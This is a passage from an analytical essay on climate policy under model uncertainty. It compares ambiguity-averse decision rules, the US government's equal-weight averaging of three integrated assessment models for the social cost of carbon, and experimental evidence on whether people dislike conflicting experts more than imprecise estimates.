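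The higher social cost has little effect on emissions, which start only 9 percent lower under the more averse government than under the neutral one. Most of the response goes into research, whose share of output rises from 0.6 percent under the neutral government to 3.3 percent under the more averse one. Barnett and his co-authors present their numbers as illustrations of mechanisms because the model is highly stylised, so the ranking of the four sources deserves more attention than the exact amounts.

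### A premium for not knowing the threshold

In *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, Titton (2026) reports that uncertainty about a tipping point raises the social cost of carbon by 12 to 50 percent. For tipping points below 2.5°C of warming, the increase is $20 to $40 per tonne of carbon equivalent.

This premium compares a government that does not know where the tipping point is with one that has complete information, so it measures the effect of not knowing. The ambiguity premiums discussed so far compare two governments that know equally little and differ only in how much they dislike ambiguity. Even a government that simply averages its models could have a premium of Titton's kind, because it would choose differently if it knew the threshold. The 50 percent is therefore not evidence against Lemoine and Traeger's 6 percent.

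Titton also finds that discovering the tipping point early reduces the premium by only 9 percent. Better monitoring would therefore be a poor substitute for cutting emissions in the coming decades.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once it is clear what each percentage compares:

| Study | Comparison | Increase in the carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger | Possible tipping point against none | Up to 45% |
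| Lemoine and Traeger | Extreme ambiguity aversion against none | 6% in 2015 |
| Berger and colleagues | Ambiguity aversion against none (ρ = 1) | 3% |
| Barnett and colleagues, 2026 | Aversion to damage uncertainty only | 4% or 9% |
| Barnett and colleagues, 2026 | Aversion to all four uncertainties | 73% or 242% |
| Titton | Unknown threshold against a known one | 12% to 50% |

Aversion to uncertainty about damage or tipping alone produces increases that are all below 10 percent. Their size depends on the size of the possible loss, as Berger and colleagues' runs with losses of 10, 20 and 30 percent show most directly. Steep damage curves alone are not enough to produce a large increase. The 2026 model includes some very steep curves, but its government expects to learn which curve is right before warming goes far beyond 2°C, and can then change course.

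How much a decision can change the odds also matters. In Berger and colleagues' model, the scientists' disagreement is all about a single event in 2100, and abatement over the century determines the warming by then. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the climate responds slowly, so a year's emissions hardly change the chance of tipping in the following year. The government therefore applies its aversion to a series of small yearly risks. This probably keeps the premium low, for much the same reason as in Jensen and Traeger's study of climate sensitivity.

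As with climate sensitivity, learning reduces the harm from ambiguity only if the government can still act on what it learns. Discovering a threshold by crossing it helps little if the change is irreversible. In Woodward and Bishop's analysis, the prospect of learning was even a reason to abate more at first.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the degree of aversion. Woodward and Bishop's maxmin rule selects the pessimist's policy outright, whereas Barnett and his co-authors can move towards the worst case gradually by lowering the adversary's penalty. They note that, apart from the averaging of climate models, some of their results are mathematically the same as those of a government with a relative risk aversion of 11 in the less averse case and 21 in the more averse one. Lemoine and Traeger raise their coefficient to as much as 100, with little effect. As in the studies of climate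 sensitivity, the coefficients are not directly comparable.

Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen (2019), in *Discounting the Future*, also find that ambiguity aversion substantially raises the social cost of carbon. In their model, however, aversion to ordinary risk and willingness to shift consumption between periods matter most.

Putting more weight on the worst case does not always strengthen the response. In the simplified version of the 2026 model, where the only uncertainty is when clean technology will arrive, research spending rises from 0.75 percent of output without aversion to 2.8 percent in the more averse case. When aversion is about seven times stronger still, spending falls to 1.55 percent. Research attracts an averse government because a breakthrough would remove a major source of uncertainty. But a government that is pessimistic enough expects the breakthrough so late that research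 seems less valuable.

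## What did the United States government do when its three climate models disagreed?

The studies so far calculate what an ambiguity-averse government would do. In 2010, the United States government had to set a figure for the social cost of carbon, and it averaged the estimates from three models, which differed by a factor of five.

Federal agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of important regulations, so they need a value for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a rule prevents. At first each agency chose its own. In one rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 per tonne for harm within the United States and $33 for harm worldwide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published preliminary worldwide figures of $40 and $68, depending on the discount rate. In 2009 the government began an interagency effort to agree on common values, which produced the Interagency Working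 Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010).

### Three models with the same inputs

The group used DICE, PAGE and FUND and gave all three the same inputs: a distribution for climate sensitivity with a median of 3°C, five scenarios for population, output and emissions, and discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent a year. It left everything else, including the damage functions, to the modellers.

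For each combination of model, scenario and discount rate, the group ran the model to the year 2300, then ran it again with a little more carbon emitted in one year. The difference between the two runs gave the extra damage in every later year. The group discounted this damage back to the year of the emission and divided it by the amount of carbon added. Because climate sensitivity was uncertain, each of the 45 combinations produced a distribution of results. For each discount rate, the group pooled the fifteen distributions with equal weights and took the mean.

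The document lists the results by scenario. Averaging over the five scenarios gives each model's own estimate for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars:

| Discount rate | DICE | PAGE | FUND | Official value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $42 | $49 | $14 | $35 |
| 3% | $28 | $30 | $6 | $21 |
| 5% | $9 | $7 | −$1 | $5 |

The group made $21 its central value. It also published a fourth figure of $65, the 95th percentile of the pooled distribution at a 3 percent discount rate, to represent higher-than-expected damage. PAGE alone would give a much higher figure, since its 95th percentiles average $112 across the scenarios.

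None of the models gives an estimate near the central value of $21. DICE and PAGE almost agree, and FUND pulls the average down. The central value would have been $29 without FUND, $18 without DICE and $17 without PAGE. At a 5 percent discount rate, FUND implies that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does slightly more good than harm. In that model, carbon dioxide helps crops grow, some regions gain from warmth, and people adapt well if the climate changes slowly. FUND also leaves out catastrophic damage, whereas DICE includes an expected loss from catastrophes and PAGE gives them a probability that rises with temperature.

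### The group's reasons for equal weights

The group explained that it chose the three models because researchers cited them frequently and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used them. It did not justify weighting them equally. It wrote that it did so "bearing in mind their different limitations", and that in this way no model or scenario counted for more than another, which only describes equal weighting.

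The rest of the document comes closer to a justification. The group relied on the modellers' judgement about damages because, with so little data, it could find no better method short of starting its own research programme. It considered attaching probabilities to the economic scenarios, but gave up because it knew too little about how likely they were. It also needed a result officials could use, and 45 distributions were "clearly too many" for a regulatory analysis.

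Equal weights are also practical because they are easy to check and hard to manipulate. If officials could choose the weights, anyone with an interest in a regulation would have a reason to press for weights that suit them. With equal weights, people would argue instead about which models to include in the average.

The group reported separate values for the three discount rates because the social cost is very sensitive to the rate and there was no consensus on the right one. The social cost is also very sensitive to the damage function, and there was no consensus on that either, but the group pooled the results from the different damage functions. One defence of this difference is that the discount rate is partly an ethical choice, which officials should see and make openly, while damages are a matter of fact. Even so, the four official values show how much depends on the discount rate but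 not that the central figure is $6 in one of the three models.

### What equal weights assume

An equal-weight average is the right expected value if the models are equally credible and each is equally likely to err high or low. Rennels and colleagues trace this practice to the principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one of them. They object that there is sometimes a reason to favour one integrated assessment model over another. FUND, for example, includes no catastrophic damage. Its developer, Richard Tol, called extreme climate scenarios one of the "big unknowns" that the model left out. Averaging FUND with the other two models treats this omission as though it were evidence for zero damage.

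In 2015 the group asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review its method. The review, *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), found that the models were not independent. A later version of PAGE took most of its damage estimates from a review of earlier versions of DICE, FUND, PAGE and a fourth model, and its estimate of damage from rising seas came from a study that used FUND. If models borrow from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and analysts who treat them as independent may underestimate the uncertainty.

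According to the Academies, dependence among the models affects the spread of the pooled results but not their central value, as long as each model is unbiased. That condition is doubtful here. In 2010 the working group listed possible shortcomings, which the Academies repeat, including incomplete treatment of catastrophes and adaptation, and uncertainty in extrapolating damage to high temperatures. Omitted harms bias all three models in the same direction, and averaging can't correct a shared error. But some errors may go the other way, since a model that underestimates how well people adapt will exaggerate the damage.

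The National Academies also criticized the differences between models that the average was meant to capture. Given the same future climate and economy, DICE and PAGE produced annual damages in 2100 four times as large as FUND's. Even with the same climate sensitivity, the models projected different rates of warming. The Academies concluded that these differences in warming came from uncoordinated choices by the developers and did not systematically represent scientific uncertainty. The average therefore partly reflected those choices.

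Others complained that nobody could tell what the official number meant. EPRI Journal's *Panel Calls for More Rigorous, Transparent, Defensible Approach to Estimate Benefits*, from a research institute of the electricity industry, describes the estimate as a combination of 150,000 values from three models whose idiosyncrasies affect the results in poorly understood ways. USEA's *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon* similarly criticizes the central value of $37, which resulted from a revision in 2013. For that revision, the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon updated its *Technical Support Document* with newer versions of the three models but did not revisit its other modelling decisions. The increase in the estimate therefore came mainly from the modellers' changes, and officials had not examined the reasons for those changes in detail.

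### Interchangeable modules

The National Academies proposed dividing the calculation into four modules: population, output and emissions; the climate; damages; and discounting. Specialists could then examine and replace each module separately. Climate scientists, for example, could supply one well-tested climate module to replace the three simplified ones in DICE, PAGE and FUND. The Academies acknowledged that separate modules may miss feedbacks, such as climate damage that slows economic growth and so reduces emissions.

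With modules, analysts still have to average, but only over the parts where experts disagree. The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) works this way. It uses one set of projections for population, output and emissions, and one climate model, both with probability distributions. The EPA could not settle on a single damage function, so it used three. DSCIM adds up damage to separate sectors in small regions, GIVE does the same country by country, and the third summarises earlier published estimates in one global formula. The EPA calculated the social cost with each and took the equal-weight average, explaining that it wanted to reflect the uncertainty and still give analysts a manageable number of figures.

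The new estimates were more than 250 percent higher, according to *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (Bledsoe, Homrighausen and Detrich, 2024). The central figure was about $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Shimberg's student thesis, which values lives in rich and poor countries equally, arrives at $380 and describes this as double the EPA's proposed value. One reason for the increase is that the EPA used a lower discount rate. Its middle rate starts at 2 percent, while the working group's was 3 percent.

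DSCIM and GIVE give similar estimates of the damage carbon dioxide does within the United States, but their agreement may mean little, because it arises partly from leaving out the same things. For a tonne emitted in 2030, DSCIM gives $14 and GIVE gives $16. DSCIM covers only five kinds of damage, and GIVE covers four of those five. Another EPA model, FrEDI, covers more than twenty, including smoke from wildfires and damage to roads from flooding at high tide. With the same projections, climate model and discounting, it gives $37, without counting Alaska or Hawaii. For methane, DSCIM and GIVE disagree widely, with estimates of $75 and $276 per tonne.

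The EPA says that any omitted damage counts as zero and that its estimates are probably too low as a result. Averaging over three damage functions accounts for the differences between them but not for misspecification, the possibility that all three are wrong.

### What became of the estimate

The official estimate has depended more on elections than on research. Soon after the Academies' review appeared, President Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the working group and withdrew its reports. *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the order to 28 March 2017. The next administration re-established the group in 2021, and the EPA used its values again until the 2023 report was ready.

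On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14154. It disbanded the group again, withdrew its documents and directed the EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from all federal permitting and regulatory decisions. In May 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-27, which instructs agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly requires it.

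The government has since begun repealing the climate regulations themselves. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* reported in September 2026 that the repeal might also prevent later administrations from restoring such limits. *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, from Congress's auditor, the GAO, records the new rule on 1 October. Later that month, the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). The EPA had prepared its 2023 report for that methane regulation.

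As of December 2026, the estimate has almost no role in federal rulemaking, but researchers still use its components. Rennels and colleagues, for example, compare five damage functions, including two that the EPA used in 2023, GIVE and a version of the global formula.

### Would another rule have changed the price?

The 2010 figures give a rough idea of how much the choice of decision rule mattered. The group ran all three models with the same economic growth, so the model with the most damage probably also has the lowest welfare. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a maxmin government would then have used the estimate from PAGE or DICE, about $30 or $28, instead of the central value of $21, an increase of at most about 40 percent. The smooth rule would have given a price between the models' average and the worst model's estimate.

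Alpha-maxmin could even have lowered the price. With PAGE as the worst case and FUND as the best, the price is roughly

6 + 24α

The alpha-maxmin price equals the official $21 when α is about 0.64. A government that gave the worst and best cases equal weight (α = 0.5) would have set the price at $18. The official figure is higher because it averages all three models, two of which are near the top of the range, while alpha-maxmin uses only the highest and lowest estimates.

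By comparison, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 2.5 percent raises the average from $5 to $35. For these three models, the discount rate mattered far more than the treatment of disagreement. Including a model with much steeper damages than any of these three might change that result.

### Averaging dollars and averaging welfare

The calculation above treats the group's dollar figures as if they measured welfare, and they do so only imperfectly. A government that wants to maximise average welfare has to value each future dollar according to how rich people will be when they lose it. Under model m, the social cost of a tonne is then

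SC_m = Σ_t β^t × D_m,t × u′(c_m,t) / u′(c_0)

where D_m,t is the extra damage in year t, c_m,t is consumption per person in that year, u′ is the extra utility from one more dollar, c_0 is consumption today and β discounts later utility. Today's consumption is the same under every model, so averaging these figures gives the correct price for a small change in emissions. The group instead applied one fixed discount rate to every future, rich or poor.

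Two of its scenarios show the effect. By 2100, output per person is about $44,000 in the richest and $28,000 in the poorest. At a 3 percent discount rate, DICE gives a social cost of carbon of $36 in the richest scenario and $22 in the poorest, even though the poorest has almost twice the emissions in 2100. This is in large part because DICE measures damage as a share of output, so a richer world loses more dollars. But with logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth about 1.6 times as much to people in the poorer world, and weighting the damage accordingly would remove nearly all of the difference. This correction is rough because it applies 2100 incomes to damage spread over three centuries.

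If a government was unsure about growth and used maxmin, an ambiguity-averse rule, it would focus on the poorest scenario. With the group's dollar figures for DICE, it would then choose a carbon price of $22, instead of the $28 it would choose by averaging. If it valued damage in terms of welfare, most of that reduction would disappear.

The working group knew about the problem. It noted that benefits are worth more if they come when consumption is low, and it included the 5 percent rate for the opposite possibility, that climate damage is greatest when people are rich. The EPA's 2023 method comes closer to the formula, because its discount rate depends on how fast incomes grow and it explicitly accounts for risk aversion. But the EPA still takes a plain average across the three damage functions, so its method is risk-averse within each function but neutral towards the ambiguity between them.

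Even a correct average price applies only to small changes in emissions. The group said its figures were meant for regulations with a marginal effect on world emissions and left open whether they suited larger policies. Choosing a whole emissions path requires comparing complete policies under each model.

### One hundred models and two ways to combine them

Rennels and colleagues make that comparison using the modular approach. Their 100 structures are the combinations of five scenarios for growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of abatement costs and five damage functions.

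The minimax-regret path reaches zero emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years before the path that maximises average welfare with equal weights. Its main advantage is in extreme outcomes. Under the minimax-regret path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the paths, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

Rennels and colleagues attribute the faster cuts to the asymmetry described earlier, in which emitting too much causes far more regret than emitting too little by the same amount. Badly wrong scenarios contribute to this asymmetry, because a government that expects low emissions will have cut too slowly if emissions turn out to be high.

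Aversion to regret may not explain the whole thirty-year gap. As noted earlier, minimising average regret should lead to the same path as maximising average welfare, yet it too gives zero emissions in 2050. The results differ because the regret calculations cover only the 100 paths that are each best for one structure, while the equal-weight path comes from a separate search and is not among them. If that search worked properly, the equal-weight path has average welfare at least as high as any of the 100. A fairer test would add it as path 101 and report its maximum regret. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from aversion to regret and how much from the restricted choice.

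The minimax-regret result is also not evidence about ambiguity aversion, because regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one under the same model, whereas ambiguity aversion depends on how well off people are under different models.

Two simplifications probably favour fast cuts. First, Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they could explore abatement costs much less fully than damages. Both versions of the costs come from the 2016 edition of DICE, and they differ mainly in whether the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits after 2050 or only after 2100. A wider range of costs could reveal cases in which rapid cuts are a serious mistake. Second, the modelled governments never learn, so unlike a real government, they can't speed up cuts that prove too slow.

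The results also depend heavily on one damage function, in which warming changes the growth rate of each country's economy. Over several centuries it produces absurd gains for cold countries, such as thousands of times their normal output, so Rennels and colleagues had to cap the gains at 500 percent. One fifth of the structures contain this function, so it gets one fifth of the weight in an equal-weight average. It matters more under minimax regret, because the structures with the largest regrets determine the choice and most of those contain it.

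## Do people treat disagreement between experts differently from one imprecise estimate?

The 2010 working group had three models that contradicted each other. If the modellers had instead all agreed on one wide range, the government would have known about as little, but its advisers would not have disagreed. Psychologists and economists call the first situation conflict and the second imprecision. Conflict aversion means preferring one agreed but imprecise estimate to precise estimates that contradict each other.

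For a numerical example, take a policy that is worth 100 if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under imprecision, two experts both put the chance of the event between 30 and 70 percent. Under conflict, one expert says 30 percent and the other says 70. The rules value the policy as follows:

| Rule | Both say 30 to 70% | One says 30%, one says 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 50 | 50 |
| Maxmin | 30 | 30 |
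| Alpha-maxmin (α = 0.8) | 38 | 38 |
| Smooth rule (θ = 0.05) | 46.8 | 41.3 |

Averaging gives 50 in both cases if the government takes the middle of the agreed range. Maxmin and alpha-maxmin use only the lowest and highest values, which are also the same.

The smooth rule can distinguish the two cases because it assigns a weight to every probability. In the table, 30 and 70 percent get equal weight under conflict, while the weight is spread evenly over the whole agreed range under imprecision. Much of the weight under imprecision is therefore near 50 percent, so expected utility varies less and the policy scores higher. Ordinary ambiguity aversion can therefore produce conflict aversion without any special dislike of disagreement between experts. But if the government put all its weight on the two ends of the agreed range, the policy would score 41.3 in both cases.

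### Students and insurers

Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed to two sources that contradicted each other. They also considered the contradictory sources less credible. When the outcome was bad, however, they split almost evenly between the vague sources and the contradictory ones. This matters for climate policy and other hazards, where the outcomes are mostly losses.

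Early evidence from insurance, which also concerns losses, did favour conflict aversion. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, asked 78 French actuaries to set premiums. They charged more when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when it was known, and more for conflicting estimates than for imprecise ones.

A larger team then ran a similar experiment with 80 insurance professionals in the United States, most of them actuaries. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked them for the lowest premium, excluding administrative costs, at which they would insure a house against $100,000 of damage. Two modelling firms supplied the yearly probability. The firms either agreed on 1 percent, agreed on a range of 0.5 to 2 percent, or disagreed, with one saying 0.5 percent and the other 2 percent.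 These are the average premiums for a one-year contract:

| Hazard | Agreed 1% | Both say 0.5 to 2% | 0.5% against 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Across all three hazards, insurers charged 4.5 percent more for conflict than for imprecision, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table uses geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers. With ordinary means, the premium is $34 higher for imprecision than for conflict. Premiums for floods and hurricanes were 8.5 and 13.9 percent higher under conflict, but neither difference is statistically significant. Fire premiums were 8.3 percent lower under conflict, a barely significant difference. Each insurer priced only three of the nine scenarios, so every figure for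 a single hazard comes from 25 to 29 people.

The experiment is also weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it seems. Insurers charged 25 to 30 percent more under ambiguity than for an agreed 1 percent risk. But the average of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, so an insurer who averaged the two figures would also charge 25 percent more. Cabantous and her co-authors try to correct for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they subtract $1,125, and 1.25 percent of $100,000 is $1,250. Subtracting $1,250 leaves an average margin of $857 for imprecision and $823 for conflict, compared with $632 for the agreed probability. The insurers were probably still somewhat averse to ambiguity, but there is no sign that they were more averse to conflict.

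The team also tested whether people might be averse to conflict because they take disagreement as a sign of incompetence. For fires, all the insurers considered both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1 percent, 79 percent did when the firms agreed on a range, and 60 percent did when they disagreed. Disagreement hurt the firms' reputations much less for floods and hurricanes, perhaps because insurers have plenty of data on house fires and expect experts to agree about them. Yet fire was the only hazard for which conflict lowered the premium, so doubts about competence don't necessarily lead to higher premiums. An insurer who knows the fire statistics might, for example, conclude that the firm with the higher figure had made a mistake.

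### When one expert is certain

Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, found the opposite of conflict aversion for unlikely losses, with people preferring disagreement between experts to a shared estimate, whether precise or imprecise. They asked 61 engineering students in Paris to choose between sure losses and a possible loss of €1,000. In one question, the chance of the loss was around 10 percent. Students would on average accept a sure loss of €146 to avoid the gamble if both experts said exactly 10 percent, and €221 if both said 0 to 20 percent, but only €102 if one said 0 and the other said 20 percent.

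When the chance of a loss was around 90 percent, conflict bothered the students more than imprecision. Baillon and colleagues explain the results at both extremes by the experts' confidence. At each extreme, one of the two conflicting experts is certain that the loss will or won't happen, and people give that expert extra weight. Baillon and colleagues consider this sensible, but warn that it gives experts a reason to exaggerate their certainty. When the estimates were 40 and 60 percent, neither expert was certain and the students treated conflict and imprecision much alike, which also fits the explanation.

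In a second experiment, 61 students in Rotterdam again treated imprecision as worse than conflict when losses were unlikely. The researchers also asked them how likely the loss was. When one expert said 80 percent and the other 100, the average answer was 91 percent, one point above the midpoint. When the experts said 0 and 20 percent, the answers did not differ detectably from 10 percent. If the students reported their beliefs accurately, extra trust in the expert who was certain can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between €102 and €221. The choices in both experiments were hypothetical, and the students received a flat fee.

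### Side by side or one at a time

These studies may disagree partly because the researchers asked the question differently. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports an experiment that asked it in two ways. When people chose between a small sure amount and a larger uncertain one, it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from conflicting or imprecise information. But when they chose directly between a lottery with conflicting information and an otherwise identical one with imprecise information, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one.

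Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, describe a task of this kind with a sure amount of $5 and a prize of $5 to $120. The conflicting sources give chances such as 25 and 75 percent, and the matching imprecise lottery has a chance anywhere between them. They also asked people how much they would regret choosing the conflicting lottery and losing. Anticipated regret is a plausible reason for the reversal, because someone who loses can think that they should have listened to the source that gave the low figure.

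Smithson's subjects chose between conflicting expert estimates and a single imprecise one, while the American insurers and Baillon's students priced each separately. The strongest evidence of conflict aversion therefore comes from direct comparison. A government seldom makes that comparison, because it has to use whatever evidence its experts have produced. It compares a policy with the status quo, which is closer to pricing one lottery at a time. If the laboratory results carry over, whether the experts disagree or share one imprecise estimate should make fairly little difference to its decisions.

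The amount people will pay may not capture their whole response, though. *Insurance Demand under Ambiguity and Conflict for Extreme Risks*, a survey of a large representative sample of the French population, found that the decision whether to insure at all followed quite a different pattern from the amount people would pay. More than a quarter refused to buy insurance. Conflict among experts could likewise affect whether a government acts but have little effect on how much it does.

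### The fear that no expert is right

If two experts say 30 and 70 percent, one of them may be right, or neither. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, measured how much people dislike each of these possibilities, using decks of cards in place of experts. Their 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan could win €20 by betting on the colour of a card. In every version a bet had an expected value of €10, as long as the subject had no reason to think one colour more likely. The versions differed in what the students knew about the deck:

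| Version | What the deck contains |
|---|---|
| Risk in two stages | 25% or 75% black cards, with equal probability |
| Model ambiguity | 25% or 75% black cards, with unknown probability |
| Misspecification | Probably 25% or 75% black cards, but possibly some other share |

The researchers also ran each version with decks that were all red or all black. On average across both sets of decks, students would give up 8.4 percent of the expected payoff to avoid model ambiguity, and another 5.3 percent to avoid misspecification. These figures are approximate, because the direct estimate for avoiding both is 10.5 percent, less than their sum. Two further experiments gave similar totals. The total was 13.1 percent among 84 actuaries at a congress in Berlin, who played for €200, and 11.2 percent among 740 students online, each of whom saw only one of the three versions.

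Not everyone shared these attitudes. About a fifth of the Bocconi students chose as expected utility predicts, and another 8 percent disliked two-stage gambles but did not distinguish between the three versions.

The experiment contains no experts and no agreed ranges, so it does not measure conflict aversion, but it does suggest one source of that aversion. When confident experts contradict each other, people may suspect that the whole field is unreliable, which is a fear of misspecification.

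### Separate attitudes to conflict and imprecision

Gajdos and Vergnaud (2013), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, derive a rule in which a person can dislike conflict and imprecision to different degrees. Each of two experts supplies a set of probabilities, which may be a single number or a range. Several of the axioms adapt those of Gilboa and Schmeidler. A new axiom, conflict aversion, requires that a policy never becomes less attractive when the experts' estimates move towards each other by equal steps, for example from 30 and 70 percent to 40 and 60.

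If there are only two possible states and the person treats them alike, the rule has just two parameters, i for aversion to imprecision and c for aversion to conflict, both between 0 and 1. The person first shrinks each expert's range towards its midpoint, keeping a fraction i of its width, and values the policy at the worst probability left in each range. The person then averages the two valuations, giving the lower one a weight of (1 + c)/2.

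In the example at the start of this section, two experts who both say 30 to 70 percent each leave a range of 50 ± 20i. Both valuations are the same, so the weights make no difference:

V(imprecision) = 50 − 20i

Under conflict there is nothing to shrink, and the valuations are 30 and 70:

V(conflict) = 30 × (1 + c)/2 + 70 × (1 − c)/2 = 50 − 20c

The person prefers imprecision to conflict if c is larger than i. If i is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the policy is worth 40 under imprecision and 34 under conflict. If c and i are both 0, the rule is averaging, and if both are 1, it is maxmin over the whole range, which again treats the two cases alike. Real experts often disagree and are also imprecise. If one expert says 30 to 40 percent and another says 60 to 70, the policy is worth 50 − 15c − 5i, which is 35.5 with the same values of c and i.

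Gajdos and Vergnaud also show what a government can lose by having a committee merge its experts' opinions before the government decides. For the person with an i of 0.5 and a c of 0.8, summarising estimates of 30 and 70 percent as "30 to 70 percent" makes the policy look better than it should. The equivalent range is 18 to 82 percent. If the experts say 0 and 100 percent, no range is wide enough, because their conflict makes the policy worth 10, while an agreed range of 0 to 100 percent makes it worth 25. In this two-state case, a single agreed range can always replace the experts' separate opinions only if i is at least as large as c.

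The rule fits the results for the French actuaries and many of Smithson's results, but it cannot reproduce those of Baillon and his co-authors. In their first experiment, when one expert said 0 percent and the other said 20 percent, students acted as if the chance of a loss was about 6 percent. The rule gives 10 + 10c percent, which is never below 10. It treats the experts symmetrically, so it cannot give extra weight to the one who is certain.

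### A bias, or a reasonable reading of disagreement?

The case for conflict aversion starts with a logical difference between imprecision and disagreement. Two experts who both say 30 to 70 percent may both be right, but if one says exactly 30 and the other exactly 70, at least one is wrong or has claimed more precision than the evidence supports. Someone who learns this has reason to trust both experts' methods less and to consider probabilities outside their estimates. Smithson's subjects did find contradictory sources less credible.

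When experts disagree, a government must also decide whom to believe, a problem it doesn't face when they agree on a range. Koundouri, Pittis and colleagues (2017), in *Alternative Types of Ambiguity and their Effects on Climate Change Regulation*, use the term deferential ambiguity for not knowing which expert's forecast to defer to. They point out that if a government believes a forecast of very high emissions and cuts emissions in response, the forecast becomes less likely to come true. Experts would therefore have to predict which of them the government will believe.

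But lower trust does not by itself make a policy worse. If the truth could lie outside the two estimates in either direction, the best guess in the example is still 50 percent, and someone who averages should value the policy as before. Wider uncertainty matters to such a person only if harm rises faster than its cause. For example, if harm is proportional to the square of warming, average harm is 10 units when one expert predicts 2°C and the other 4°C, but about 9.3 when both agree on a range of 2 to 4°C with every value equally likely. A government could then have a reason to cut emissions more when experts disagree, even if it were neutral towards ambiguity.

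Critics of conflict aversion can point out that conflict and imprecision often differ only in presentation. Suppose twenty research groups publish twenty curves for climate sensitivity, and a panel turns them into one "likely" range. The panel adds no evidence, yet a conflict-averse government would be more comfortable with the single range, and could even get one by asking its experts to agree on a joint statement. The reversal between separate and direct choices is a further sign that the aversion is not a stable judgement about evidence.

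Agreement is also weaker evidence when experts share their sources, as the models behind the social cost of carbon did. Two experts who independently estimate 30 and 70 percent may know more between them than two who agree but share sources, and a government can ask why they differ. Cabantous and her co-authors suggest testing whether people see conflict as a lack of knowledge that better advisers could reduce, and imprecision as randomness that nobody can reduce. If they do, further research would often be a better response to conflict than a more cautious policy.

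It is therefore reasonable to treat disagreement as evidence that someone is badly wrong, but that evidence fits most naturally in the set of models and their weights. A government that widens its set because the experts disagree, and then applies a high c, counts the same disagreement twice. The experiments give little support for adding a separate penalty, since the effect is small or absent when people price each case separately and can reverse for unlikely losses.

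## Which models or expert camps should enter the set?

If disagreement between experts belongs in the set of models, the government has to decide which models to put there, and that decision can determine the policy. Take the mild model A and the severe model B again, and add a model C, in which the hazard does enormous harm almost whatever the government does:

| Policy | Model A | Model B | Model C |
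|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Moderate action | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Strict action | 70 | 65 | 5 |

With only models A and B in the set, maxmin selects strict action. When model C is added, the lowest expected utilities are 0, 10 and 5, so maxmin selects moderate action. The more pessimistic set leads to a weaker policy because, in model C, the added burden of strict action outweighs its added benefit. The choice now depends only on a 5-point difference in model C, where nearly everything is lost. An equal-weight average favours moderate action with or without model C.

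Averaging has a different weakness, which is that duplicate models can change the policy it favors. Suppose other teams copy model A and publish it under new names. With four copies of A and one of B, the equal-weight average gives doing nothing and moderate action 84 each. With five copies of A, doing nothing scores 86.7 and moderate action 85, although nobody has learned anything about the hazard. The copies don't affect maxmin, since they don't change any policy's lowest expected utility.

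The smooth rule has both weaknesses. With θ at 0.1 and equal weights on A and B, it narrowly selects strict action, but giving model C a weight of 1 in 2,500 changes the choice to moderate action. Copies also affect the choice, and copies of the severe model affect it more than copies of the mild one. With θ at 0.05 and equal weights on A and B, the rule selects moderate action. If every copy counts as a separate model, it takes 73 copies of the mild model to change the choice to doing nothing, but only two of the severe model to change it to strict action. With averaging, it takes five copies in either case.

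### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists face the problem of copies in practice. Most climate projections come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research groups run the same experiments on their own models. Knutti (2010) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relied largely on averages of these models in its 2007 report, and asks whether it was time to abandon "one-model-one-vote". He traces the phrase "the end of model democracy" to a remark by Vladimir Kattsov at a 2006 meeting of the panel. Pirtle (2010) objected that researchers commonly treated the models as independent without checking, and so placed too much confidence in their agreement.

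Some climate models overlap in obvious ways. *ClimateSet* (2023), which presents a collection of climate-model output for machine learning, notes that ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric component as the HadGEM3 models. Other entries are newer versions of an older model, or the same model at a different resolution. The number of runs also varies from one to 97 per model, so an average over runs would mostly reflect the models with the most runs.

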